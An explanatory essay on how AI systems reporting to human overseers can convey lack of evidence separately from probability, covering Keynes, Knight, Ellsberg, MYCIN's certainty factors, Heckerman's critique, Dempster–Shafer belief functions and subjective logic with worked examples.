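# How AI systems should represent ignorance separately from risk when reporting to human overseers

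## The difference between an uncertain system and an uninformed one

Many AI systems report probabilities, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant, that a payment is fraudulent or that a program will fail. The overseer, the person who must approve, block, check or act on the report, needs to know both how likely the event is and how much evidence supports the estimate. A single probability conveys only the likelihood. This problem is older than computing, and statisticians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to report the state of the evidence as well, including certainty factors, belief functions, imprecise probabilities and probability distributions over probabilities.

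Two systems assess a change to a company's software before it goes live, and both give the overseer an identical report of a 50% chance that the change will cause an outage. System A bases its figure on 1,000 comparable changes, of which 500 caused an outage. System B has no record of any comparable change and outputs 50% because nothing in its data favours either answer.

Suppose that a change that works is worth $10,000 to the company, an outage costs $10,000, and blocking the change costs nothing. If the overseer must decide at once, approving has an expected value of zero under either report. Now suppose that the overseer can first try ten comparable changes on a test server, where an outage harms nobody. Ten more cases can move A's estimate from 500 in 1,000 only to between 500 and 510 in 1,010, or 49.5% to 50.5%. B's estimate could move much further. If the overseer begins by treating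 every outage rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then k outages in ten trials give an estimate of (k + 1)/12, by Laplace's rule of succession. Ten trials without an outage lower B's estimate to 8%, and ten outages raise it to 92%. The overseer then approves after four outages or fewer and otherwise blocks. The eleven possible counts are equally likely on this assumption, so running the trials first is worth about $2,270 on average for B, compared with about $12 for A.

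The same is true of deferring to a better-informed colleague. Someone who knows how often such changes fail can tell A's overseer almost nothing new, but can supply almost everything missing from B's report.

### Terms

Here, risk means uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are well supported by evidence, as with a coin known to be fair. Ignorance means lacking the evidence needed to determine the probabilities. The uncertainty in A's 50% is nearly all risk, while in B's it is nearly all ignorance.

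A probability here is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects an event. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey tied such numbers to action, so that a person with a belief of 1/3 would accept a bet at 2 to 1. The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the given event. Suppose 200 of A's 1,000 changes altered a database and 150 of those caused an outage. The probability of an outage given an altered database is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. Of the other 800 changes, 350 caused an outage, or about 44%.

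Bayes' theorem turns a conditional probability round, and it is the standard rule for revising a belief in a hypothesis H when evidence E arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the belief before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the belief after it. In A's record, the chance that a change altered a database, given that it caused an outage, is 0.75 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 30%. Laplace's rule comes from applying Bayes' theorem to a prior that treats all possible outage rates as equally likely.

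Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) treats epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment can reduce, so the boundary between the two depends on which experiments are available. For example, recording more changes of the same general kind will not help A's overseer, but checking whether this change alters a database will. Researchers dispute how far the distinction can be relied on. Most work on uncertainty in language models, according to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, measures total uncertainty and uses it to accept or reject an answer, and a filter like that would treat A and B alike.

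A system is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. B always reports 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated by luck wherever half of all changes fail.

### Keynes, Knight and Ellsberg

A has what the economist John Maynard Keynes called weight, and B lacks it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes argued that the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes metaphorically described probability as the difference between the two amounts of evidence and weight as their sum. A has 500 cases on each side, so the difference is 0 and the sum is 1,000. For B, both are 0. Keynes illustrated the distinction with two urns. One holds equal numbers of black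 and white balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture in which each ball is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing white is 1/2 from either urn, but the weight is greater for the first.

Keynes distinguished weight from two more familiar quantities. The first is the probability that a probability is correct. A probability worked out properly from thin evidence has low weight, but it is still correct because it reflects what that evidence supports. The second is the width of an error range. Keynes imagined a quantity that might be any whole number from 5 to 9, and then further evidence that rules out 6 and 7. The new evidence adds weight, but it also increases the spread of the estimate. A narrow range is therefore often, but not always, a sign of ample evidence.

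Keynes could think of no clear example in which the weight of evidence should change a decision, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The test-server calculation is a partial answer to both doubts, since the overseer should pay up to $2,270 for the trials in one case and up to $12 in the other. It is only partial because the larger figure depends on the assumption that all outage rates are equally likely.

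Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, published in the same year (1921), draws a similar distinction in different terms. Knight used "risk" when the distribution of outcomes across a group of cases is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" when it is not known, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to a group. This corresponds roughly to ignorance as defined above. Knight thought the difference does not affect how a person acts in a single isolated case. Similarly, both systems give an overseer who must decide at once an expected value of zero. But Knight conceded that hardly any decision is isolated. An overseer who approves 100 changes of A's kind can plan for about 50 outages and will almost never see more than 65. With 100 changes of B's kind, the overseer has no grounds for ruling out 5 outages or 95, and so cannot sensibly decide how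 many engineers to keep on call.

Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, challenged even the claim about the isolated case. He was disputing the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that a rational person's choices always reveal definite probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns with 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random wins $100, and a wrong one wins nothing. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whether the bet was on red or on black.

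No single probability fits that pattern. Let p be the person's probability of red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for red implies that p is less than 1/2. Preferring Urn II for black implies that 1 − p is less than 1/2, so p is more than 1/2. A small minority preferred Urn I both times, which produces the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. Ellsberg concluded that something besides payoffs and likelihoods affected people's choices. He called it ambiguity, a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict.

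This was weak evidence about people in general. Ellsberg put hypothetical bets to colleagues, many of them economists and statisticians, and some, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. The result mattered because several others, including Savage, understood that their choices conflicted with the axioms, thought it over and kept their choices. Ellsberg also noted that a bettor who may pick the colour freely can avoid the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose it, which makes the chance of winning from Urn I exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The overseer of a software change can't do the same, because they can't choose to win if the change causes an outage.

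### Why even odds do not express ignorance

B's 50% depends on how the possibilities are divided. Its designers could defend 50% as the right number for someone who knows nothing, using what Keynes called the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one to another. With two possibilities, outage and no outage, each gets 1/2. But if we split the first into an outage that starts in the database and an outage that starts anywhere else, each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. The chance of an outage rises to 67%, although nobody has learned anything about the change.

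Keynes used geography to show that treating possibilities as equally likely out of ignorance leads to contradictions. To someone who knows nothing of the sizes or populations of countries, a man is as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France. Together, these judgements make him twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France, but the same principle also makes the British Isles and France equally likely. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. If the volume of a given mass lies somewhere between 1 and 3, indifference makes it equally likely to be above or below 2. Density is the reciprocal of volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and indifference makes it equally likely to be above or below 2/3, which corresponds to a volume of 1.5.

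How the possible states of the world are divided can reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two options and two states. The first option pays 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second option pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the second state is split into two that don't differ in any relevant way, and all three states get equal probabilities, the averages become 4 and 5, so the second option wins.

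Applying indifference only to the finest possible list of outcomes fixes the problem for two coins, where that list is the four combinations of heads and tails. But an outage has no finest list, because an engineer can always divide its causes further. A's estimate does not have this problem, because the 500 outages still add up to 500 in 1,000 however anyone sorts them by cause.

The $2,270 figure has a subtler version of the same problem. It came from treating every outage *rate* as equally likely. The alternative is to treat every *sequence* of results as equally likely, so that each change has an even chance of failing whatever happened to the others. Both assumptions give 50% for the next change. Keynes used two face-down cards from different packs to show how the assumptions differ once evidence arrives. After the first card turns out to be black, the chance that the other is black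 is 2/3 assuming equally likely proportions, and still 1/2 assuming equally likely arrangements. Keynes favoured the arrangements. For B's overseer, that choice would mean that ten outages in a row leave the estimate at 50%, and that the trials are worth nothing. An even prior therefore doesn't determine how far the estimate should move when evidence comes in, which is what the overseer most needs from B.

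George Boole held that the proper symbol for complete ignorance is the indefinite form 0/0, not the fraction 1/2. John Norton developed this idea in *Ignorance and indifference* (2008), arguing that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. Suppose an outage could happen in two mutually exclusive ways. Someone who is completely ignorant should take the same attitude to each of these, to "outage", and to "no outage". If that attitude is a probability x, then x = x + x, so x must be 0. But the probabilities of "outage" and "no outage" must add up to 1. Norton's conclusion is about complete ignorance, which is rare, and a system with a little evidence may be in a better position. Still, the argument rules out reading B's 50% as a plain statement that B has no evidence.

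### Answers missing from the list

The true answer may also be missing from the options a system considers. A software change might cause no outage but quietly corrupt customer records, and a system built to choose between "outage" and "no outage" has no way to represent the corruption. More data on outages would not reveal the gap. William Fauriat (2026) writes in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that a model's error bars do not widen to reflect what lies outside its specification. Fauriat's examples include the financial models in use before 2008, which never generated a scenario in which mortgages failed together across distant regions.

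The review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) treats "ignorance" as a separate category for cases in which even the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown. The word has a wider sense here, so the possibility that the answer is missing from the list needs a separate mention wherever it matters. An overseer who faces ignorance within the list can collect cases, but one who suspects the list is incomplete has to look for possibilities that nobody has written down, and a report computed from the list doesn't show when to start looking.

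### Four questions for any way of reporting ignorance

Each formal scheme for reporting ignorance has to answer four questions, and a plain probability does well on only some of them.

1. *Does it separate A from B?* A plain probability does not, since both come out at 50%.
2. *Does it update sensibly?* One further outage should take A from 50% to about 50.05%. By Laplace's rule it takes B to 67%. The bare number 50% does not determine which of these moves is right.
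3. *Does it guide a decision?* Here a plain probability is strong. Combined with the costs, it yields an expected value and a choice, and a richer report that leaves the overseer unable to choose has given up something of value.
4. *Can anyone check the report?* Over many cases an auditor can compare stated probabilities with how often the events occurred. A claim of ignorance is harder to audit, because the change will either cause an outage or not, and neither result shows whether the system had grounds for its number.

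## MYCIN's certainty factors

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and blood infections. Physicians often have to choose antibiotics for these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. It eventually had about 500 rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". For example, the evidence might be that the organism takes up a particular stain and grows in clumps, and the hypothesis might be that staphylococcus is infecting the patient. Such evidence is rarely conclusive, so nearly every rule had a number indicating its strength.

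Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who published the method behind these numbers in 1975, first meant them to be probabilities. They gave up the idea partly because of how specialists reacted. A specialist might agree that certain findings supported streptococcus with a strength of 0.7, but refuse to say that the same findings supported "not streptococcus" with a strength of 0.3. In probability theory, the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation must add up to 1, but the specialist saw the missing 0.3 as an absence of support, not as evidence for anything. A practical obstacle was that Bayes' theorem needs many prior and conditional probabilities. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, names the lack of data for estimating them as the main limit on the theorem's use in medicine.

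### Belief, disbelief and their combination

Shortliffe and Buchanan measured support for a hypothesis and support against it separately. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the measure of belief (MB) and the measure of disbelief (MD) are:

MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), if e makes h more likely, and otherwise 0

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h), if e makes h less likely, and otherwise 0

MB is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. A finding that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 covers half the distance from 0.2 to 1, so its MB is 0.5. MD is the corresponding share of the distance down to 0. The certainty factor is the difference:

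CF = MB − MD

A certainty factor (CF) in MYCIN runs from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved). A CF of 0.7 for streptococcus means a CF of −0.7 for "not streptococcus", so there is no remainder of 0.3 to assign. In practice, specialists supplied the CFs directly, without working out probabilities.

Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses a burglar-alarm example to show how certainty factors (CFs) combine. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, phones to say Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, reports the same. Watson's call supports "alarm" with a CF of 0.5, Gibbons's call supports it with 0.9, and the alarm supports "burglary" with 0.99.

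When two rules favour the same hypothesis, the parallel rule adds their CFs and subtracts the product. The two calls give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Watson's call covers half the distance to certainty, and Gibbons's covers nine-tenths of the rest. When the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for the next, the serial rule multiplies the CF of that conclusion by the CF of the next rule, so the CF for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. If the intermediate conclusion has a negative CF, the next rule contributes nothing.

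When a rule needs several pieces of evidence together, the strength of its conclusion depends on the weakest of them. Heckerman's example is a rule that chest pain and shortness of breath together support a diagnosis of heart attack with a CF of 0.9. If a grimace supports chest pain with a CF of 0.7, and clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with a CF of 0.9, the CF for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

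### Two meanings of zero

If MYCIN has no evidence about a hypothesis, MB and MD are both 0, and so is the CF. If it has strong evidence on both sides, with MB and MD both at 0.7, the CF is also 0. A physician should respond differently to these cases. The obvious step when there is no evidence is to order a test, but when there is strong evidence on both sides, it makes more sense to ask whether a sample was contaminated or the patient has two infections. Subtracting MD from MB to get the CF discards the information that distinguishes the two cases.

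Systems A and B get the same certainty factor (CF). Suppose that each past outage in A's record counts as evidence for an outage with an MB of 0.01, and each success counts as evidence against one with an MD of 0.01. Under the parallel rule, 500 outages give an MB of 1 − 0.99^500, or 0.993. The 500 successes give an equal MD, so A's CF is 0. B has no cases, so its CF is also 0. In Keynes's terms, the CF reflects the balance of the evidence but not its weight. Reporting MB and MD separately would have distinguished A from B, but only roughly, because both measures approach 1 as cases accumulate and then barely change.

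MYCIN later stopped storing the pair. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, explain that the subtraction let one negative rule cancel any number of positive ones. Eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring MB to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then cut the CF to 0.199. Many of MYCIN's rules treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so the program dropped a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence supported. In about 1977 a colleague, Bill van Melle, changed the formula to:

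CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − min(MB, MD))

Under the new formula, the same evidence gives 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99. The formula also let MYCIN keep one running total for each hypothesis and update it as evidence arrived, which saved computation. But equal and opposite evidence still gives 0, and after the change nobody could tell from the stored number whether a 0 meant balanced evidence or no evidence.

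The numbers on the rules were similarly ambiguous. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, a CF of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a well-established 20%, or that the rule's author suspected a link and was only 20% sure of it. An author who was 90% certain that a strength should be 0.5 could not record that doubt. Some numbers also reflected the stakes. The specialists gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills burned patients, so that the program would not overlook it.

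### Changes in belief and levels of belief

A certainty factor (CF) measures how much evidence changes a belief, not how strong the resulting belief is. Adams showed that confusing the two can put hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8, their CFs are 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The second hypothesis ranks higher, even though it is less probable, because the evidence raised its probability more.

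Buchanan and Shortliffe accepted the criticism but thought the flaw did little harm in MYCIN. When many organisms could be the cause, each has a small prior probability, and the certainty factor is then close to the probability after the evidence. MYCIN also recommended treatment for a group of the most likely organisms, so it did not have to pick one. They conceded that MYCIN used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where the priors can't both be small because one must be at least 0.5.

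Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper written in the mid-1980s, point out that MYCIN's builders asked specialists for levels of belief, but the program combined the answers as if they were changes in belief. The builders asked questions such as how strongly a specialist believed a hypothesis given some evidence. Suppose a specialist thinks a hypothesis is 50% likely both before and after learning of a finding. The finding is worthless as evidence and should have a CF of 0, but the natural answer to the question is 0.5. Two such findings combine to 0.75 and three to 0.875, so the program would assign high certainty to the hypothesis without any evidence. Horvitz and Heckerman found the same fault in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine. Its experts rated from 0 to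 5 how strongly a finding should bring a disease to mind, and the program added up the ratings.

### Likelihood ratios and hidden assumptions

The 1975 definition also conflicts with the requirement that the order of the evidence not matter. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, first published in 1986, starts from a probability of 0.4 and applies one piece of evidence with a CF of 0.7 and another with a CF of −0.5. If the positive evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41, whereas in the reverse order it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

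Heckerman's solution was to keep MYCIN's combining rule and replace the definition. The new one uses the likelihood ratio, written λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form. The odds on the hypothesis after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by λ. If a certainty factor is defined as

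CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 when λ is below 1,

then the parallel rule in its revised form follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent in a sense explained below. Watson's call has a CF of 0.5, so λ is 2. Gibbons's call has a CF of 0.9, so λ is 10. Together they multiply the odds by 20, and a λ of 20 is a CF of 0.95, as before.

This reading also explains why the specialist would not assign the other 0.3. A CF of 0.7 measures how far the findings shift the odds towards streptococcus, so it does not imply a shift of 0.3 in the other direction. The probabilities for and against streptococcus still add up to 1, but calculating them requires a prior, which MYCIN did not use. In Heckerman's version of the alarm story, the chance of a burglary before any calls is 0.01%. Given the other probabilities in that version, the two calls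 raise it to only about 0.16%. A homeowner who took the CF of 0.94 for a probability would be wrong by a factor of nearly 600. An overseer has the same difficulty with any decision that depends on expected value, since calculating it requires the probability itself.

The likelihood ratio λ does not distinguish having no evidence from having evidence that cancels out. A finding with a λ of 4 and another with a λ of 1/4 multiply to 1, the same value as no evidence. Heckerman's axioms require this, because they assign 0 both to "no information" and to the combination of any certainty factor with its opposite. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the logarithm of λ in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence, because logarithms of ratios add up like weights on a scale. Unlike weight in Keynes's sense, Peirce's weights cancel when they are on opposite sides. A program can still show the difference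 by listing the weight of each finding, because an empty list looks different from a long list that adds up to zero. The Glasgow Dyspepsia system, which Heckerman describes, displayed these weights to explain its reasoning.

Heckerman's derivation also showed that MYCIN's parallel rule is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is very hard to meet when there are more than two hypotheses. Suppose an observer is trying to identify an aircraft from its speed and size, and the two clues are independent for any given type. They are not independent among all the aircraft of other types, because a high speed makes some of those types more likely, and those types have typical sizes. Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted to avoid the independence assumptions of the simple Bayesian programs of their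 day, but in cases like this one the certainty-factor model requires stronger independence assumptions than those programs did.

Adams had derived a related restriction differently, by assuming that findings were independent in the whole population as well as among people with the disease. If the prior is 1 in 11 and one finding has an MB of 0.7, a second finding cannot have an MB above about 0.04, because the probability of disease given both findings would then exceed 1. MYCIN let a specialist enter 0.7 for both.

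Evidence that shares a source clearly breaks the independence assumption. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, when radio, television and newspapers might all report thousands of deaths. If each report has a CF of 0.5, the three together give 0.875. That may be reasonable if three reporters investigated separately. If all three outlets repeated one telephone interview, the CF should stay near 0.5 because there is only one piece of evidence. The model gives 0.875 in both cases. This error makes a system look better informed than it is, which matters to any overseer who wants to know how much evidence supports a report.

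### Rules that cannot stand alone

MYCIN's design was appealing in large part because specialists could add rules one at a time. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, argues that uncertain rules can be written separately but are rarely independent in meaning. A rule of logic holds whatever else is true. For example, parallel lines do not meet, however someone learned that they were parallel. But uncertain rules often depend on how the evidence arose.

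Suppose Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm really rang, but less likely that a burglar caused it. With Heckerman's probabilities, the chance of a burglary falls from 0.16% to 0.06%. MYCIN's method passes any increase in belief in the alarm on to the burglary, so the CF for a burglary rises from 0.94 to about 0.99. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries doesn't fix this, because it would make Holmes less worried about burglars after every earthquake report, even if nobody had phoned about an alarm. A correct set of rules would need one for every combination of observations, or 8 rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten.

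MYCIN's developers had noticed the problem. In a 1976 memo that Buchanan and Shortliffe reprint, Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, wrote three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain and the presence of many clouds each supported rain with a CF of 0.1, while summer counted against it with a CF of −0.9. Each number looked reasonable by itself. Combined, they gave −0.71, but Clancey judged that all three facts together warranted 0.5. Clouds and a forecast of possible rain are stronger evidence of rain in summer because both are unusual then.

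Heckerman preferred to use a belief network instead, a diagram that shows which events directly influence which others and gives probabilities for each event given its direct influences. It handles the earthquake correctly because the alarm has two possible causes in the diagram, and evidence for one reduces belief in the other. A later study directly compared certainty factors with probabilities in Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease.

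### Why MYCIN still gave good advice

Experts approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice in two early evaluations, which its developers could cite as evidence that the program worked. But the experts knew they were judging a computer, and nobody knew how high a human specialist would have scored. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book, describes how these weaknesses led to a blinded study.

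*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the results of a test of MYCIN's treatment recommendations. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the recommendations without knowing who had made them or that one prescriber was a program.

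| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's recommendations, those of three of the faculty specialists, and the treatment actually given all covered the treatable organism in every case. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The study is good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists did.

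MYCIN's performance on the ten test cases is limited evidence for certainty factors (CFs). In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the cases after rounding the CFs on all the rules to coarser scales. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that rounding the positive values to the nearest 0.2 did not change the recommended treatment in any case. When the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so an error in ranking them may not affect the prescription.

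Adams suggested that MYCIN avoided the model's theoretical problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that programs in many other fields would not avoid them. Buchanan and Shortliffe's account of the rules supports this explanation. Few chains were long enough for errors to build up through repeated multiplication, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so there were no CFs to combine. Few rules had negative CFs, so strong evidence on both sides probably seldom cancelled out. System A, by contrast, has a record of 500 cases on each side.

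By 1984 Shortliffe was working with the mathematician Jean Gordon on Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets belief not assigned to a hypothesis remain uncommitted instead of counting toward its negation.

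## How belief functions represent ignorance

Dempster–Shafer theory combines two pieces of work with different aims. In 1967 the statistician Arthur Dempster published a way to calculate upper and lower probabilities when an observation fits several answers at once. Glenn Shafer's book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) used the same mathematics to describe how strongly evidence supports a belief. The name now covers several models that share formulas but differ in interpretation. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) blames this shared name for most of the confusion in the literature. The theory is still in use, and Pichon (2025) lists applications in machine learning, risk analysis, medicine and defence in *Introduction to belief functions*.

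### Mass, belief and plausibility

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among single answers. A belief function can also assign part of the total to a set of answers, so evidence that narrows a question without settling it need not favour any one answer in the set.

The frame of discernment, written Θ, is the list of mutually exclusive answers under consideration, and the theory assumes that it contains the true one. A mass function m gives every set of answers a number from 0 to 1. The numbers sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0. The mass m(X) is the portion of belief that the evidence commits to the set X as a whole, with no indication of how to divide it among the members of X. A claim A is also a set of answers, and two quantities describe its support:

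Bel(A) = the sum of m(X) over all non-empty sets X that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(X) over all sets X that share at least one answer with A

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the mass that supports A. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the mass that does not contradict it, and it equals 1 − Bel(not A). The gap between the two is the mass that supports neither A nor its negation.

Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, illustrate this with a patient whose jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Before any evidence about the cause arrives, the whole frame gets a mass of 1 and every smaller set gets 0. A probability distribution with 0.25 on each disease would imply more knowledge than the physician has. Next, a finding supports a cause inside the liver to degree 0.6, but does not help to choose between hepatitis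 and cirrhosis. The set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.6. The other 0.4 stays on the whole frame, whereas in probability theory it would go to gallstones or cancer. The belief intervals, from Bel to Pl, are:

| Claim | No evidence | Support of 0.6 for a liver cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | [0, 1] | [0.6, 1] |
| Hepatitis | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Gallstones or pancreatic cancer | [0, 1] | [0, 0.4] |
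| Gallstones | [0, 1] | [0, 0.4] |

The interval for hepatitis does not move, because the finding says nothing about which liver disease the patient has.

Belief functions do what MYCIN's specialists had asked for. If the evidence supports streptococcus to degree 0.7, the theory assigns the remaining 0.3 to the whole frame, not to "not streptococcus". It also separates the two cases that MYCIN scored as 0. With no evidence, the interval for streptococcus is [0, 1]. If one finding supports streptococcus to degree 0.7 and another opposes it equally, Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way of combining independent evidence, gives an interval of about [0.41, 0.59].

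For System B, all the mass goes to the set {outage, no outage}, and the interval for an outage is [0, 1]. Splitting "outage" into outages that start in the database and outages that start elsewhere doesn't change the interval, whereas the same split raised the probability of an outage from 50% to 67% when probability was divided equally among the outcomes. The interval still depends on the frame being complete, although Smets's version of the theory allows mass to fall outside the frame.

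Smets argues that no other belief function fits complete ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three propositions, A, B and C, is true, and you haven't read any of them. You have no reason to believe one more than another, so you give each the same belief, x. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so you give "A or B" x as well. But the belief in "A or B" can't be less than the sum of the beliefs in A and B, so x must be 0. Norton's similar argument ruled out probabilities, but belief functions allow x to be 0 because the beliefs in a claim and its negation need not add up to 1.

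### Subjective logic

The definitions above do not determine how 1,000 past cases should become masses. Treating System A's record as a known chance would put 0.5 on each answer and give the interval [0.5, 0.5]. A thousand cases are not quite proof of a chance, however, so a little mass should stay on the whole frame. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in the 1990s, has a formula for how much. It describes the evidence on a yes-or-no question with three numbers that sum to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, the mass on the whole frame. After r cases in which the event happened and s in which it did not:

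b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for the initial ignorance. A larger weight would make u shrink more slowly. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability to assume when there is no evidence, and a single estimate is then b + a × u. With a base rate of 1/2, the running example gives:

| System | b | d | u | Interval for an outage | Single estimate |
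|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | [0.499, 0.501] | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | 50% |
| B after one outage | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | [0.333, 1] | 67% |
| B after ten outages | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | [0.833, 1] | 92% |

The single estimates match Laplace's rule because each triple corresponds to a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the possible outage rates p with a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). For a base rate of 1/2, α is r + 1 and β is s + 1. B has α = β = 1, so its density is flat, as Laplace's rule assumes. The formula that narrows B's interval of [0, 1] relies on this same flat prior, although the interval seems free of assumptions.

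Readers can also easily mistake A's interval, 0.499 to 0.501, for a range that probably contains the true outage rate. The width of a belief interval is the mass that remains uncommitted. A's Beta distribution gives the rate only about a 5% chance of lying in that interval, and the central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. Uncommitted mass falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases, while the range of likely rates narrows only with the square root of that number.

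For questions with more than two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. Evidential deep learning, which trains neural networks to estimate their own ignorance, uses the Dirichlet version.

### What a degree of belief measures

An overseer can't use a belief of 0.6 without knowing what the number means. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, explains such numbers by comparing evidence with testimony. Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car, and 90% of witnesses like Betty have proved reliable. If Betty is reliable, the tree fell. If she is not, it may still have fallen, because an unreliable witness can be right by accident. The belief that the tree fell is therefore 0.9, the belief that it did not is 0, and the remaining 0.1 is assigned to the frame, the set of both possibilities.

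Shafer's more general comparison is to a randomly coded message. Betty knows the answer to a question and writes down a true statement about it. Sally picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and uses it to send the statement. The recipient doesn't know which code Sally picked, so he decodes the message with every possible code. The belief in a claim is the total probability of the codes whose decoded message implies that claim. In the jaundice example, the finding is like a message that decodes to "hepatitis or cirrhosis" under codes with a total probability of 0.6 and to "one of the four diseases" under the rest. *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (Denœux, 2020) describes the same idea as evidence with several possible interpretations, each with its own probability. The mass on the whole frame is then the probability of knowing nothing, as Denœux describes it in *Theory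 of belief functions*.

Belief and probability can differ even when the evidence is the same. In an example from Smets, a witness with a reliability of 0.7 says that a killer was male, and before the testimony both sexes were equally likely. The probability that the killer was male is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, but the belief is 0.7. Smets leaves out the extra 0.15 because the testimony doesn't justify it. He would include it only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

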